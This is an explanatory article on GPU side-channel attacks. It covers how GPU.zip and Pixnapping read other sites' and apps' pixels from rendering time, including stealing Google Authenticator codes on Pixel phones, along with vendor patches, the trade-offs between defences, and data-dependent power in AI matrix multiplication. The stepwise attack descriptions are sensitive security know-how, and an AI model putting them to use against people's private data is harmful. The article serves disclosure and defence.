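The attack is too slow to copy a whole page. At 6.2 pixels per second, a full screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would take almost four days. A username takes up far fewer pixels, and it can be valuable to an attacker because it identifies someone who thought they were browsing anonymously. Some people leave a page with a game or a long video open for half an hour, and might not find a busy graphics processor suspicious. They would probably have to keep the page visible, though, because browsers generally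 stop calling requestAnimationFrame in hidden tabs.

The risk in 2023 was therefore small for the web as a whole, but real for users of the few sites that met every condition. InfoQ (2025) also considers GPU.zip to have been no major concern for website data, and attributes this to browsers' restrictions on frames and cookies. In Chrome, that protection depended largely on each website's settings.

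Those settings protect only against other web pages. According to The Hacker News (2025), the later attack Pixnapping exploits the same side channel from an ordinary Android app.

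## Pixnapping: reading other apps' pixels on Android

GPU.zip could steal private content only if the browser and the target site both let a web page embed the site in a frame. *Pixnapping* (Wang, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary Android app does not face this restriction. The app can open another app, cover it with semi-transparent windows and work out what it displays from how long the phone takes to draw the windows. The researchers used this method to steal login codes from Google Authenticator within the 30 seconds that each code is valid.

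The first author is Alan Wang. His co-authors include Yingchen Wang, who led the work on GPU.zip, and Kohlbrenner and Shacham, who tested browsers' floating-point defences in 2017. The subtitle, "Bringing Pixel Stealing out of the Stone Age", is a pun on the name of Stone. The attack moves Stone's 2013 design from the browser to the phone.

### Why the browser's restrictions no longer help

An Android app consists of activities, each of which is roughly one screen. An app can send the system a message, called an intent, to open an activity in another app. For instance, a restaurant guide can open a map at the right address. The other app then starts as usual, with the user's account and data.

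InfoQ compares this layering of apps with the use of iframes on the web. Each part of the browser attack has a counterpart:

| GPU.zip in a browser | Pixnapping on Android |
|---|---|
| A page displays the target site in an iframe | An app opens the target app, or a website in Chrome, with an intent |
| The browser must send the user's cookies to the frame | The user is already logged in to the app or to Chrome |
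| The target site must allow framing | The target must have a screen that other apps can open |
| SVG filters process the pixel | Semi-transparent windows and Android's window blur process the pixel |
| The page times its frames in JavaScript | The app times the frames directly |

Pixnapping also bypasses websites' protections. The malicious app can open a site in a Chrome custom tab, a browser window that other apps can launch. The site loads as the main page instead of in a frame, so a ban on framing has no effect and Chrome sends the site's cookies as it would on any visit.

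Pixel stealing had also never exposed secrets that exist only on the phone, because no web page can display them. These include Google Authenticator codes and the Google Maps Timeline, which records where the user has been.

The victim has to install and open the malicious app, as The Hacker News points out, which is a bigger step than visiting a web page. But the app requests no permissions, so Android shows the user no warning. Guardsquare's *How Android Developers Can Mitigate Risks of Pixnapping-style Attacks* (2025) calls the lack of permission requests the most novel aspect of the attack, although pixel-stealing web pages never needed permissions either.

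Apps can ask Android to block screenshots, but this does not stop the attack. Guardsquare, which sells app security software, found that the setting keeps content out of screenshots, but the system still draws it. According to CyberInsider's *New Pixnapping attack steals Signal messages and 2FA codes from Android devices*, the attack read Signal messages with Signal's screen security switched on.

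The attack cannot steal anything that the target app never displays. Google Authenticator calculates its codes from a secret key stored on the phone, but it does not show the key alongside the codes. An attacker can therefore steal individual codes but not the key, which would let them generate every future code.

### From another app's pixel to a drawing time

The phone's graphics system combines all visible windows into one picture. If an opaque window covered the target app completely, the system would have no reason to draw what lies underneath. The malicious app therefore uses windows that are partly transparent, and the system has to include the target's pixels in its calculations. The attack runs as follows:

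1. The malicious app opens the screen that contains the secret.
2. It covers that screen with a mostly opaque window that has a single transparent point above the chosen pixel.
3. It adds a window with a heavy blur, which enlarges the pixel.
4. It adds more semi-transparent windows, which turn the pixel's colour into a difference in drawing time and amplify it.
5. It measures how long the frames take to draw, decides whether the pixel is white, and moves the transparent point to the next pixel.

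Kaspersky's *Pixnapping vulnerability* describes the blur in step 3 as a magnifying layer. A blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which spreads one pixel's colour over a larger area. The mask has hidden everything else on the target's screen, so only the chosen pixel can change the result.

The layers in step 4 serve the same purpose as the repeated feBlend filters in GPU.zip, but the colours have the opposite effect. In the browser, a white pixel became noise and took longer to draw. On Android, white pixels are drawn quickly and pixels of any other colour slowly, as Alan Wang explained to the journalist Dan Goodin. When the screen shows dark text on a white background, the non-white pixels are parts of characters.

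*Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the app uses native code, which runs directly on the processor, for precise timing and control of memory. Native code does not seem essential, because in the code that Alan Wang and colleagues later published, the native part only demonstrates that an Android app can run such code.

The researchers also hide the attack from the user behind another window. When Guardsquare rebuilt the attack without the original code, the overlays flickered visibly, so an attacker has to do some work to hide them.

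### Speed on five phones

Alan Wang and colleagues tested Google's Pixel 6, 7, 8 and 9 and Samsung's Galaxy S25, running Android 13 to 16. They used the same 48-by-48-pixel checkerboard as most of the browser attacks. Particle.news' *Researchers Unveil 'Pixnapping' Android Attack That Steals On‑Screen Data in Seconds* reports speeds of roughly 0.6 to 2.1 pixels per second, so reading the checkerboard would take 18 to 64 minutes.

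The leak rate therefore cannot exceed 2.1 bits per second on the fastest phone or 0.6 on the slowest. These limits are in the same range as GPU.zip's results on desktops and laptops. On the Pixel 6, GPU.zip read 0.2 pixels per second in Chrome, so even the slowest phone in the new tests was about three times as fast.

The researchers then copied private content from apps and websites:

- the name and home address in a Google account
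- the newest email in Gmail
- a Google Maps Timeline entry
- a text message and a Signal message
- the account balance in the payment app Venmo
- the latest conversation with the AI service Perplexity

The Perplexity attack reads the conversation from the phone's screen, as it would any other text. It does not depend on how or where the AI model runs.

Copying the Gmail message took between 10 and 25 hours. If the fastest phone needed 10 hours and the slowest 25, the copied area contained between 54,000 and 76,000 pixels, equivalent to a strip only 50 to 70 pixels high on a screen 1,080 pixels wide. Phone screens have such high pixel density that even a line or two of text contains tens of thousands of pixels.

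An attack of that length is hard to carry out on a phone in normal use. In their instructions, the researchers say to leave the phone alone throughout, keep it upright and set a long screen timeout. The Gmail attack fails if a new email arrives and moves the old one down. Content that rarely changes, such as a home address, is an easier target, because a malicious app could open the same screen again later and continue. The published code also relies on fixed screen positions, which the researchers warn could change at any time.

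Google told Goodin in October 2025 that it had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

### What causes the difference in time

A difference in drawing time alone does not show that compression is the cause, because GPU throttling could also slow drawing. Taneja and colleagues had read pixels on a Pixel 6 Pro by making its GPU throttle, and a phone that spends hours drawing blurred windows might well throttle too.

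To find the cause on the Google phones, Alan Wang and colleagues measured the GPU's memory traffic along with the drawing time. These phones have Mali GPUs, designed by Arm, and an Arm profiling tool counts how much data the GPU reads from memory outside the chip. The researchers repeated the test with different numbers of stacked windows. If one colour causes both more reads and longer drawing times, compression is a likely explanation. The tool also displays the phone's thermal state, and the paper describes a separate check to rule out the clock-speed effects behind Hertzbleed and Hot Pixels.

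GPU.zip reported only preliminary traffic measurements for Arm's GPUs, so these tests considerably strengthen the evidence that those GPUs use compression. They do not show how the compression works.

Alan Wang and colleagues did not run this test on the Galaxy S25, which has a Qualcomm GPU. They showed that an app on that phone can tell pixels apart by how long they take to draw, but not why the times differ. The S25 also has different graphics software and needed its own version of the enlargement step. PiunikaWeb's *Severe Pixel vulnerability lets apps leak on-screen data like 2FA codes* (2025) attributes the timing differences to GPU compression in general, but the evidence for the S25 doesn't establish that.

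Compression is still plausible there, since Qualcomm mentions it in its documents. Throttling is also possible, since the Hot Pixels attack worked on the OnePlus 10 Pro, another phone with a Qualcomm GPU. The cause matters because a fix aimed at compression would not help a phone that leaks through its clock speed.

### Stealing a code that lasts 30 seconds

Many websites use two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity after the password. Google Authenticator supplies this proof as a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds. At 2.1 pixels per second, an attacker can read only 63 pixels in that time, far too few for a picture of six digits.

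The app always displays its digits in the same font and at predictable positions, so the attacker can identify them without recovering the whole image, by checking a few pixels that differ between the possible characters, as in Stone's method for reading text. On a pocket calculator, for example, each digit consists of seven bars, and checking five of them (all except the bottom and lower right bars) identifies any digit. A phone's font offers many more pixels to choose from, so the attacker can look for more efficient combinations.

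Ideally, four pixels are enough for each digit, so 24 would identify the whole code. Even so, the attack needed faster settings than the earlier ones. According to the passage of the paper that Goodin quotes, the researchers made three changes:

- They took 16 time measurements per pixel instead of 34 or 64.
- They cut the pause between pixels from 1.5 seconds to 70 milliseconds.
- They used the phone's clock to start exactly when a new code appeared.

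The shorter pause matters most. With 24 pixels, pauses of 1.5 seconds would add up to 36 seconds, longer than the code stays valid, while pauses of 70 milliseconds add up to less than two seconds. Taking fewer measurements reduces accuracy. If the errors are independent, an average of 16 measurements is twice as noisy as an average of 64.

The researchers tried to steal 100 different codes on each Google phone:

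| Phone | Complete codes recovered | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 6 | 73% | 14.3 |
| Pixel 7 | 53% | 25.8 |
| Pixel 8 | 29% | 24.9 |
| Pixel 9 | 53% | 25.3 |
| Galaxy S25 | None within 30 seconds | – |

The researchers could not recover a code in time on the S25 because the measurements were too noisy. Some descriptions of the attack leave this out. Particle.news lists the S25 among the phones on which the researchers recovered codes in under 30 seconds, and Wang, in a Stanford talk also titled *Pixnapping*, said the attack lets any malicious app steal the codes.

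These success rates require high accuracy for each digit, because a single wrong digit makes the code useless. If errors are independent, a digit that is right with probability q gives a correct six-digit code with probability q⁶. The 73% on the Pixel 6 corresponds to about 95% accuracy per digit, the 53% on the Pixel 7 and 9 to 90%, and the 29% on the Pixel 8 to 81%. If the attack read four pixels per digit and every wrong pixel spoiled the code, the accuracy per pixel would be about 99% on the Pixel 6 and 95% on the Pixel 8. An accuracy of 95% per pixel would be more than enough to copy a picture, but it would make about seven in ten codes wrong.

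A failed attempt sets the attacker back only slightly, however, since a new code appears every 30 seconds and any valid code will do. At the measured rates, three attempts in a row would produce at least one correct code 98% of the time on the Pixel 6, 90% on the Pixel 7 and 9, and 64% on the Pixel 8. The attacker can't tell which of the three codes are correct without trying them, and a website may block the account after several wrong codes.

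The attacker also needs the victim's password and has to enter the code in time. On the Pixel 7, 8 and 9, a successful theft leaves four or five seconds on average before the next code replaces the stolen one. An automated login could enter the code in that time, and many services accept a code for a short while after it expires. On the Pixel 6, the attacker has more than 15 seconds.

### How much prior knowledge is worth

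A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it contains about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000), however many pixels are used to display it. An attacker who copies the whole picture spends nearly all of the time on pixels that are the same for every digit or can be inferred from pixels already read.

Suppose that each digit fills an area of 40 by 60 pixels. The six digits then contain 14,400 pixels, and the time needed to read them depends on the method:

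| Method | Pixels read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pixnapping, whole picture, 0.6 pixels per second | 14,400 | 6.7 hours |
| Pixnapping, whole picture, 2.1 pixels per second | 14,400 | 1.9 hours |
| The 2017 attack on Firefox, whole picture, 17 ms per pixel | 14,400 | 4.1 minutes |
| Pixnapping, chosen pixels, 0.6 pixels per second | 24 | 40 seconds |
| Pixnapping, chosen pixels, 2.1 pixels per second | 24 | 11 seconds |

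The digit size is an assumption, and the last two rows combine the ideal pixel count with the ordinary attack's speeds. The actual thefts took 14 to 26 seconds, which is within that range.

Knowing the font and layout speeds up the attack by a factor of 600, compared with 3.5 for switching from the slowest phone to the fastest. Even Kohlbrenner and Shacham's attack on Firefox would be too slow to copy the whole picture before the code expired, but a phone that leaks one or two pixels per second can reveal the code in time if the attacker knows which pixels to read. Leak rates are therefore useful for comparing side channels but are a poor guide to whether a particular secret is safe.

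Login codes suit this method unusually well. They have a fixed length and use only ten possible characters, and digits in most fonts are equally wide, so the position of the sixth digit does not depend on the first five. Letters usually differ in width, so to read a message, the attacker would have to work from left to right and calculate where each letter begins, and one mistake could shift everything that follows.

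Guardsquare's *Attack techniques overview* describes stealing conversations and Timeline entries as less practical for now, because it takes several hours without a similar optimisation. With one, a 100-character message would need 600 pixels, assuming six ideal pixels per character as in the estimate for Wikipedia usernames. At the speeds above, that would take 5 to 17 minutes, plus time for any repeated measurements to correct errors.

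The attack also depends on details that vary between phones. A different text size, a dark colour scheme or an update to the target app can move or change the chosen pixels. The published attack works only with Android's light colour scheme, though the researchers say they could adapt it to the dark one. They also provide a tool for finding the right pixel positions by hand. This preparation is worthwhile for a popular app with a standard layout, because the attacker can reuse it on every phone of the same model with the same settings.

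### Replication and later discoveries

Guardsquare reproduced the attack in October 2025, before the original code was public, and recovered a company logo from another app's screen. This shows that others can carry out the attack using the published description. Guardsquare gave no figures for speed or accuracy, so it did not independently check the success rates for login codes.

The researchers found a way around Google's first patch, released in September 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48630* (2026), a March entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes a second vulnerability, a side channel in the part of Android that draws and combines windows. The vulnerability affects Android 14 to 16 and could give an attacker access to the GPU's cache. INCIBE lists its severity as high, at 7.4 out of 10, while The Hacker News reported a medium score of 5.5 for the first vulnerability.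 Alan Wang's website lists both vulnerabilities and three Google patches under the Pixnapping paper.

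## What chip, browser and phone makers did, and which defences work

Google has issued patches for Pixnapping on Android, and since June 2026 Chrome has blocked the image filters that the browser attacks need. Both measures restrict what one program can do with another's pixels and leave the hardware unchanged. As of October 2025, no GPU maker had committed to fixing the compression leak in hardware, according to PiunikaWeb.

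### The disclosures of 2023

Both research groups reported their findings in March 2023. Taneja and colleagues told Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Intel and Google's Chrome team about Hot Pixels. All of them acknowledged the problem, and the researchers discussed possible defences with Chrome's security team. Wang and colleagues told Google and six GPU makers (AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm) about GPU.zip.

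Most of the GPU makers declined to act on GPU.zip. One replied that the leak was outside its threat model, the set of attacks its products are supposed to withstand. Another considered it the responsibility of software, which is hard in practice because applications can neither see the compression nor turn it off. Apple and Google were still deciding what to do in August 2023.

*Publications* (2023), a GPU.zip author's list of papers, noted in November 2023 that a fix for the Mesa graphics library was in progress, but gave no details.

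In a statement that Slashdot reproduced, Google said that websites can already prevent the attack by refusing to appear in frames, and that Chrome's default cookie setting also gives significant protection. Both points are correct, but the protections depend on each site's settings, and Wikipedia's settings had allowed the attack.

According to Hot Pixels, Chrome's developers were also considering a more general measure, which was to stop sending cookies to frames from other sites, as Safari already did. Google has since dropped the idea. Chrome Platform Status, Google's list of browser changes, refers to an announcement that Chrome will maintain its current approach to third-party cookies (those of sites other than the one the user is visiting). A site can therefore still mark its login cookie for use in frames.

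### Chrome's ban on filters

Safari's developers had restricted filters on frames years earlier. In June 2017 Jackson (2017), in *Restrict filtered painting across cross-origin boundaries with transforms*, recorded the change in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. (*EXAM* nevertheless read pixels in Safari, so either its target was not a frame from another site or the restriction has a gap.)

Chrome followed nine years later, mainly because of a different attack, described in the December 2025 blog post *SVG clickjacking*. The work began when its author, rebane2001, tried a decorative glass effect made of SVG filters on a frame from another site and was surprised that it worked.

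In clickjacking, a malicious page disguises a framed page so that the user unknowingly clicks on something in it. SVG filters make the disguise much more powerful, because they can change what the user sees according to the pixels in the frame. rebane2001's bug report to Mozilla, *SVG filters can be applied to cross-origin iframes, enabling SVG clickjacking*, gives the example of a filter that reads letters from the framed page and turns them into a QR code. If the user scans the code, the text goes to the attacker, so the malicious page doesn't have to read any pixels itself or measure timing.

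In the discussion of that report, one participant argued that sites already had a solution, since they could refuse to be framed. Another regretted not having pushed harder for a ban on applying filters to frames from other sites when Safari introduced one, and posted usage figures. In Firefox 145, roughly one in 18,000 pages that desktop users visited applied such a filter, and about one in 2,700 did on Android. A ban would therefore affect very few pages, and those would lose a visual effect but still show the frame.

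According to rebane2001, Chrome's developers at first also considered clickjacking the responsibility of websites and gave a browser fix low priority. They later raised the priority to medium. In April 2026, Chromium's *Intent to Ship* announced a ban. The first reason it gave was SVG clickjacking, and the second was timing attacks, for which it linked to Stone's 2013 paper. Ari Chivukula, who proposed the change, thought allowing only some filters might also work but saw a "real need to patch in the meantime".

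Chrome 150, released on 30 June 2026, no longer applies SVG filters to frames from other sites, frames with special restrictions or embedded plugins such as PDF viewers (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 150*, 2026). The three browser attacks of 2023 all applied SVG filters to a frame from another site, so none should work as published in Chrome 150. Stone had suggested the same ban to Mozilla more than a decade earlier. Firefox still allowed filters on all frames in April 2026, and Mozilla was considering a change.

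The current draft of W3C's *Filter Effects Module Level 1* also advises browsers not to apply SVG filters to frames from other sites. Chivukula (2026) submitted the new text in April, in *Document Clickjacking Attacks*. Atkins (2026) replied that there was no good reason to extend the ban to frames from the same site, because a page can read those anyway. The draft keeps the old rule that a filter on private content must take the same time whatever the pixels, but notes that hardware can cause timing differences.

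The ban has two limits. First, the W3C draft covers only filters that a page defines in SVG. CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, also has built-in effects such as blur(), which the draft describes as equivalent to particular SVG filters. A page might still be able to use these effects to keep the GPU busy with another site's pixels, as an attack through clock speed requires. GPU.zip's attack also multiplies the pixel by noise, which the built-in effects can't do because none of them combines two images.

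Second, the ban does not cover links on the attacker's own page. More than five years after Safari restricted filters on frames, Taneja and colleagues could still detect which sites a Safari user had visited. They recommended banning filters on both frames and links.

### Android's patches

Google learned of Pixnapping in February 2025, according to 9to5Google, and issued a first patch that September under the identifier CVE-2025-48561. (CVE numbers are standard labels for publicly known vulnerabilities.)

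According to The Hacker News, the attack works only if the malicious app can get another app's screen drawn, make the system process that screen's pixels, and measure an effect that depends on their colour. Google's patch targeted the second condition. Google explained in its patch note that requesting "lots and lots of blurs" makes pixel stealing possible, and that an app probably has no good reason to request so many.

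Alan Wang and colleagues soon got around the September patch by changing the attack's timing, and they kept the details private while phones remained vulnerable. Google told The Hacker News in October that the patch had only partially solved the problem and that another would follow in December.

The Android Open Source Project (2025) published its December bulletin on schedule. Phones with a security patch level of 5 December 2025 or later have all of its fixes, which should include the second Pixnapping patch that Google had promised. Google sent the update to all of its own phones that it still supported. INCIBE listed the second vulnerability in March 2026, and Google has now made three patches.

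App developers can do little by themselves. According to InfoQ, the researchers want Android to let sensitive apps opt out of having other apps' windows layered over them, and to limit what an attacker can measure. An opt-out would block the first step of the attack, so it would work whatever causes the timing differences, which is especially important for the Galaxy S25, where the cause is unknown. However, legitimate apps that display semi-transparent windows over others would no longer work on top of the protected ones.

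### Which defences stop which channel

The clock-speed and compression attacks share most of their steps in the browser, so a defence that blocks one of those shared steps stops both attacks. A hardware defence usually stops only one. The table covers attacks by web pages, except for the row on sensors.

| Defence | Clock speed | Compression | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site refuses framing | Stopped for that site | Stopped for that site | Other sites cannot embed it |
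| No cookies for frames from other sites | Logged-in content protected | Logged-in content protected | Embedded pages cannot recognise the user |
| No SVG filters on frames from other sites | Published pixel attacks stopped | Published pixel attacks stopped | A few pages lose an effect |
| Coarser timers | Slowed | Slowed | Less precise games and animation |
| Restricted sensor access | Only sensor-based attacks stopped | Not stopped | Monitoring tools need more rights |
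| Running below power and heat limits | Stopped | Not stopped | Lower performance |
| Better cooling | Stopped if heat is the limit | Not stopped | Larger, more expensive devices |
| Fixed-ratio compression | Not stopped | Stopped | Lower image quality |
| Hardware switch for sensitive images | Not stopped | Stopped for those images | New hardware and more memory traffic |

The most complete protection a website can give its users is to refuse to load in a frame on other sites, and Wang and colleagues recommend this for every site that displays sensitive information. It takes a line or two of configuration, but it is unsuitable for pages meant to appear on other sites, such as comment boxes. Browsers can protect logged-in content on every site by withholding cookies from embedded pages, but a comment box could then no longer identify the user.

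### Why moving filters back to the CPU does not help

GPU.zip relies on compression inside the GPU, so a browser could avoid it by running its filters on the CPU. But Safari did that, and Taneja and colleagues still used the CPU's clock speed to work out which sites a user had visited.

Using the CPU also brings back a faster kind of attack. In *Pixel Thief*, O'Connell, Aben Sour and colleagues (2024) stole pixels in Firefox and Chrome by monitoring the CPU's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Browser makers had removed the observable differences in running time, but one filter function still accessed different parts of memory depending on the pixels. For example, a function might look up each new colour in a table, at a position that depends on the old colour. Even if every lookup takes the same time, the cache can reveal which part of the table the function used.

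The W3C rule requires only equal running times, so a filter could satisfy it and still leak in this way, although the filter would not be constant-time code in the full sense.

Chrome's use of the GPU did not prevent the attack, because browsers switch to their CPU filters under certain conditions. *Pixel Thief* identifies and uses those conditions. Kohlbrenner and Shacham had used a similar weakness in 2017, when an oversized filter made Chrome fall back on the CPU.

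O'Connell and colleagues report that the attack leaked 267 bits per second. At 60 screen refreshes a second, that is more than four bits per refresh, whereas earlier attacks could read at most one pixel per refresh. At one bit per pixel, it is also about 43 times as fast as GPU.zip on its fastest machine. The 2,304-pixel checkerboard used to test GPU.zip would take about nine seconds to read instead of just over six minutes.

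O'Connell and colleagues also used the attack to read text from a framed page and to find which sites a user had visited. They made the search for visited sites even faster by assuming that the user had visited only a small share of the listed sites. Moving filters to the CPU would therefore close the GPU's compression channel but expose users to a much faster attack. Chrome's ban removes the problem for frames from other sites, whether the filter runs on the CPU or the GPU.

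### Timers and sensors

A less precise clock makes every timing attack harder, but an attacker can compensate by measuring for longer. Hot Pixels did this by drawing each pixel 200 to 400 times. If black and white pixels differ by 0.5 ms in drawing time per frame, the difference grows to 125 ms over 250 frames, so even a clock that advances only every 100 ms could reveal it.

Adding random errors to the clock has a similar effect. If the errors are independent, they average out, and the number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, so tripling the noise means nine times as many measurements.

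Such a delay is most useful for secrets that expire quickly. Stealing a login code on the Pixel 6 took about half the time that the code stays valid, so a defence that tripled the time needed to steal it would make most of these thefts fail. A home address doesn't expire, so the same defence would only make the attacker wait longer. Browsers also can't make frame timing very coarse without disrupting animation.

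Restricting access to sensors is easier but protects against fewer attacks. It would stop the attack that recognises websites on a Mac. Google restricted access to temperature readings on its phones, but not to power readings. Operating systems could require special privileges for all of these readings, but that would not stop attacks from web pages, which rely on timing alone.

### Cooling and power limits

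Taneja and colleagues suggest running a chip well below its power and heat limits, so that it doesn't have to slow down when some data takes more power to process. Their test with the RX 6600's clock locked at a lower speed supports this.

Capping GPU speed to prevent throttling can slow a thin device substantially. In the M1 MacBook Air, floating-point division slowed the GPU to about 70% of its top speed. To avoid throttling during that work, the laptop would have to keep its GPU at or below that speed all the time, even during short tasks that end long before the chip gets hot. Heavier work or a warm room would require a lower limit.

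Better cooling avoids this loss, but only if heat limits the chip. It worked for the Mac mini but not for the RX 6600, which reached its power limit despite strong fans. Cooling also does not stop the compression channel, since GPU.zip read pixels even on a Mac mini.

### Changing the compression

Turning compression off everywhere would close the compression channel, but Wang and colleagues consider this unworkable because GPUs depend on compression to save memory bandwidth. Their measurements suggest that drawing a black image would take about 11% longer on the Intel i7-8700 and 34% longer on the AMD Ryzen 7 4800U if the GPU had to move the image in full, as it does with noise. Those tests moved large images repeatedly, so most programs would probably slow down less.

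Another option is to make every image compress by the same amount. Some GPU makers have proposed a method that discards detail whenever lossless compression fails. On the i7-8700, the GPU would have to compress noise to the same 14 bits per pixel as a plain image. DRAM traffic would then no longer depend on the content. But a browser may process an image in dozens of steps, and small losses at each step could add up to visible damage. White pixels would also still use more power than black ones, so the frequency channel would remain.

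Wang and colleagues found a way to avoid compression on current Intel chips, whose GPUs compress images stored in one memory layout, tile-Y, but not in another, tile-X. Graphics software could therefore store sensitive images in tile-X. But Intel hasn't promised to keep that layout uncompressed, and a new chip or an update to an existing one could add compression without warning.

The researchers propose making such a promise official. Software could use a hardware setting such as "disable data-dependent compression" for a particular image, and GPU makers would commit to respecting it without having to reveal their algorithms. GPUs already store metadata on which small blocks of an image they have compressed, so a future version could also mark the blocks that they must leave uncompressed.

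For this to work, the mark has to follow the data. If a browser protected only the framed page, the first filter would copy its pixels to a new, unprotected surface. The researchers suggest using established methods for tracking how information moves through a program. The W3C draft already requires browsers to label a filter step as "tainted" if it uses private pixels and to pass the label on to every later step. A browser could, in principle, pass the same label to the GPU.

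Only the marked images would lose the benefit of compression, so this should slow the GPU much less than turning compression off everywhere. Coordination is harder, because GPU makers would have to add the setting, graphics drivers would have to make it available, and browsers and operating systems would have to use it correctly. Existing GPUs might never support it.

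## How data changes the power, speed and memory traffic of AI computations

GPUs that run AI models also use more power on some data than on others, and when they reach a power limit, they run more slowly on the data that takes more power. The GPUs in GPU.zip compress images automatically, but Nvidia's data-centre GPUs compress a computation's data only if a program requests it, which common AI software apparently does not do.

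### Matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend much of their computing time on matrix multiplication. Each layer combines a list of activations, which are numbers computed from the user's input, with a table of weights, which are numbers fixed during training. To get one output, the GPU multiplies each activation by the matching weight in one column of the table and adds up the products. With activations 2 and 3 and weights 4 and 5, the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23.

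The GPU handles many lists at once, as the rows of a matrix. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × K × N multiplications and about as many additions. Like the constant-time filters in browsers, standard routines do the same work whatever the values are.

As with those filters, the energy depends on how many bits switch from one value to the next. BF16, a common number format in AI, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Going from 1 to −1 changes only the sign bit, while going from 1 to −0.6 changes five of the 16 bits. The products and running sums change too, so a matrix of varied numbers causes far more switching than one that repeats a single number.

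### How much the power changes

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of 64-bit numbers on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. The GPU used up to 67% more power with random values than with a fixed value, a difference of 159 watts (W). That implies roughly 237 W for the fixed value and 396 W for random ones. Bhalachandra and colleagues attributed the difference to switching in the arithmetic circuits and estimated that the switching adds at most about 8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

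AI models rarely use 64-bit numbers. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, tested shorter formats: 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, 8-bit integers, and 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, the GPU's special circuits for matrix multiplication. They used an A100 with a 300 W limit and matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, and changed only the contents:

| Change to the matrices | Effect on power |
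|---|---|
| Wider spread of random values | Little effect |
| Larger average value, same spread | Can be lower for floating-point numbers |
| Only a few distinct values | Lower |
| More randomly flipped bits in identical values | Higher |
| Values sorted by size | Can be lower |
| Some values replaced with zeros | Lower |
| Zeros added to sorted matrices | Can be higher |

The largest change was 38%. Tensor cores working on 16-bit numbers, the usual choice for AI, used the most power.

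The floating-point format explains some of these results. Doubling every number in a matrix changes only the exponents, so the digits vary as much as before and the wider spread has little effect on power. Random numbers close to 1,000 share their sign, exponent and leading digits, so fewer bits flip. Scattered zeros probably raise the power used to process a sorted matrix because they interrupt its runs of similar numbers.

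Gregersen and colleagues also compared power with the Hamming weight of the values and with how closely the bits of the two matrices matched. In the floating-point formats, power was usually lower when the weight was lower and the bits matched more closely. They hypothesize that bit flips explain the differences in power, but this has yet to be tested. The trends were similar on Nvidia's V100 and H100 and weaker on an older RTX 6000.

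Power measurements sometimes shifted by up to 10 W when the researchers moved to another virtual machine, even with identical settings, probably because individual chips differ slightly. The researchers therefore ran all the main experiments on the same virtual machine. This variation also matters for anyone trying to infer data from power measurements.

### From a power difference to a time difference

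In these A100 tests, the running time did not depend on the matrices' contents. Gregersen and colleagues had picked a matrix size that did not consistently make the GPU throttle, and the average time for each format stayed the same to within microseconds. The contents affect the running time only when the GPU reaches a limit that makes it throttle.

A simple model of a chip's power shows why:

power = P₀ + a × c × V² × f

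P₀ is the power that does not depend on the clock speed, a is the share of the circuits that switch in each cycle, c is a constant of the chip, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. The data changes a. If a rises when the power is already at the limit, the chip has to reduce f, and usually V with it.

Suppose a GPU has a power limit of 700 W and a P₀ of 200 W. Multiplying one matrix takes 25 milliseconds (ms) and uses 500 W of switching power at 1,800 megahertz (MHz), which puts the GPU exactly at its limit. A second matrix causes 5% more switching. It would need 525 W for switching at the same speed, or 725 W in total, so the GPU slows down.

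- If the voltage cannot fall any further, switching power is proportional to f. The speed drops to 1,800 × 500/525 = 1,714 MHz, and the multiplication takes 26.25 ms.
- If the voltage falls in proportion to the speed, switching power is proportional to f³. The speed then needs to drop only to 1,771 MHz, and the multiplication takes about 25.4 ms.

A 5% difference in switching causes a 1.6% to 5% difference in time. With a power limit of 800 W, both multiplications would have taken 25 ms.

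Ujeniya's *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU* reports that the data changed the speed of two GPUs but only the power draw of the third. He filled matrices with random numbers, steadily rising numbers or a constant. Nvidia's A40 reached its 300 W limit with all three, and ran slowest on the random numbers and fastest on the constant. An A100 with a 400 W limit ran at 1,410 MHz with all three, and only its power draw differed. An H100, which the computing centre had capped at 500 W instead of the usual 700 W, also ran slowest on random numbers.

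The random matrices pushed Ujeniya's A100 to its power limit without slowing it. In Bhalachandra and colleagues' test, they pushed the GPU close to its limit, and it ran about 4% slower than with fixed values. When GPUs run this close to the limit, ordinary differences between chips could determine whether any time difference appears.

The effect also appears in AI software. Horace He, then a developer of PyTorch, the most widely used software library for neural networks, published a short PyTorch test program in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024), under the username Chillee. The program fills matrices in different ways, times their multiplication and converts the time to operations per second.

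### A benchmark that went wrong

The most recent measurements began with a mistake, described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026). The team was comparing two ways of moving data between GPUs while training a language model, and matrix multiplications of the same size seemed to run faster with one of them. But one version used ordinary random weights, while the other used whatever values were already in memory. When both used the same weights, the advantage disappeared.

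They then isolated the effect on one B300, a current Nvidia GPU, by changing only the BF16 weights. The single multiplication in the table below takes about 35 trillion operations. The grouped one splits the same amount of work into eight separate multiplications, which suits models that send each piece of input to a few specialised parts of the network.

| Weights | Grouped (ms) | Single (ms) |
|---|---|---|
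| Random, normal distribution | 31.06 | 24.72 |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.68 | 25.83 |
| Same size, random sign | 25.98 | 24.16 |
| All the same value | 20.61 | 24.35 |
| All zeros | 18.90 | 19.42 |

Compared with normally distributed weights, all-zero weights reduced the time for the grouped multiplication by 39% and for the single multiplication by 21%. Constant weights reduced the grouped time by a third but barely changed the single time, which no simple rule about repeated values can explain.

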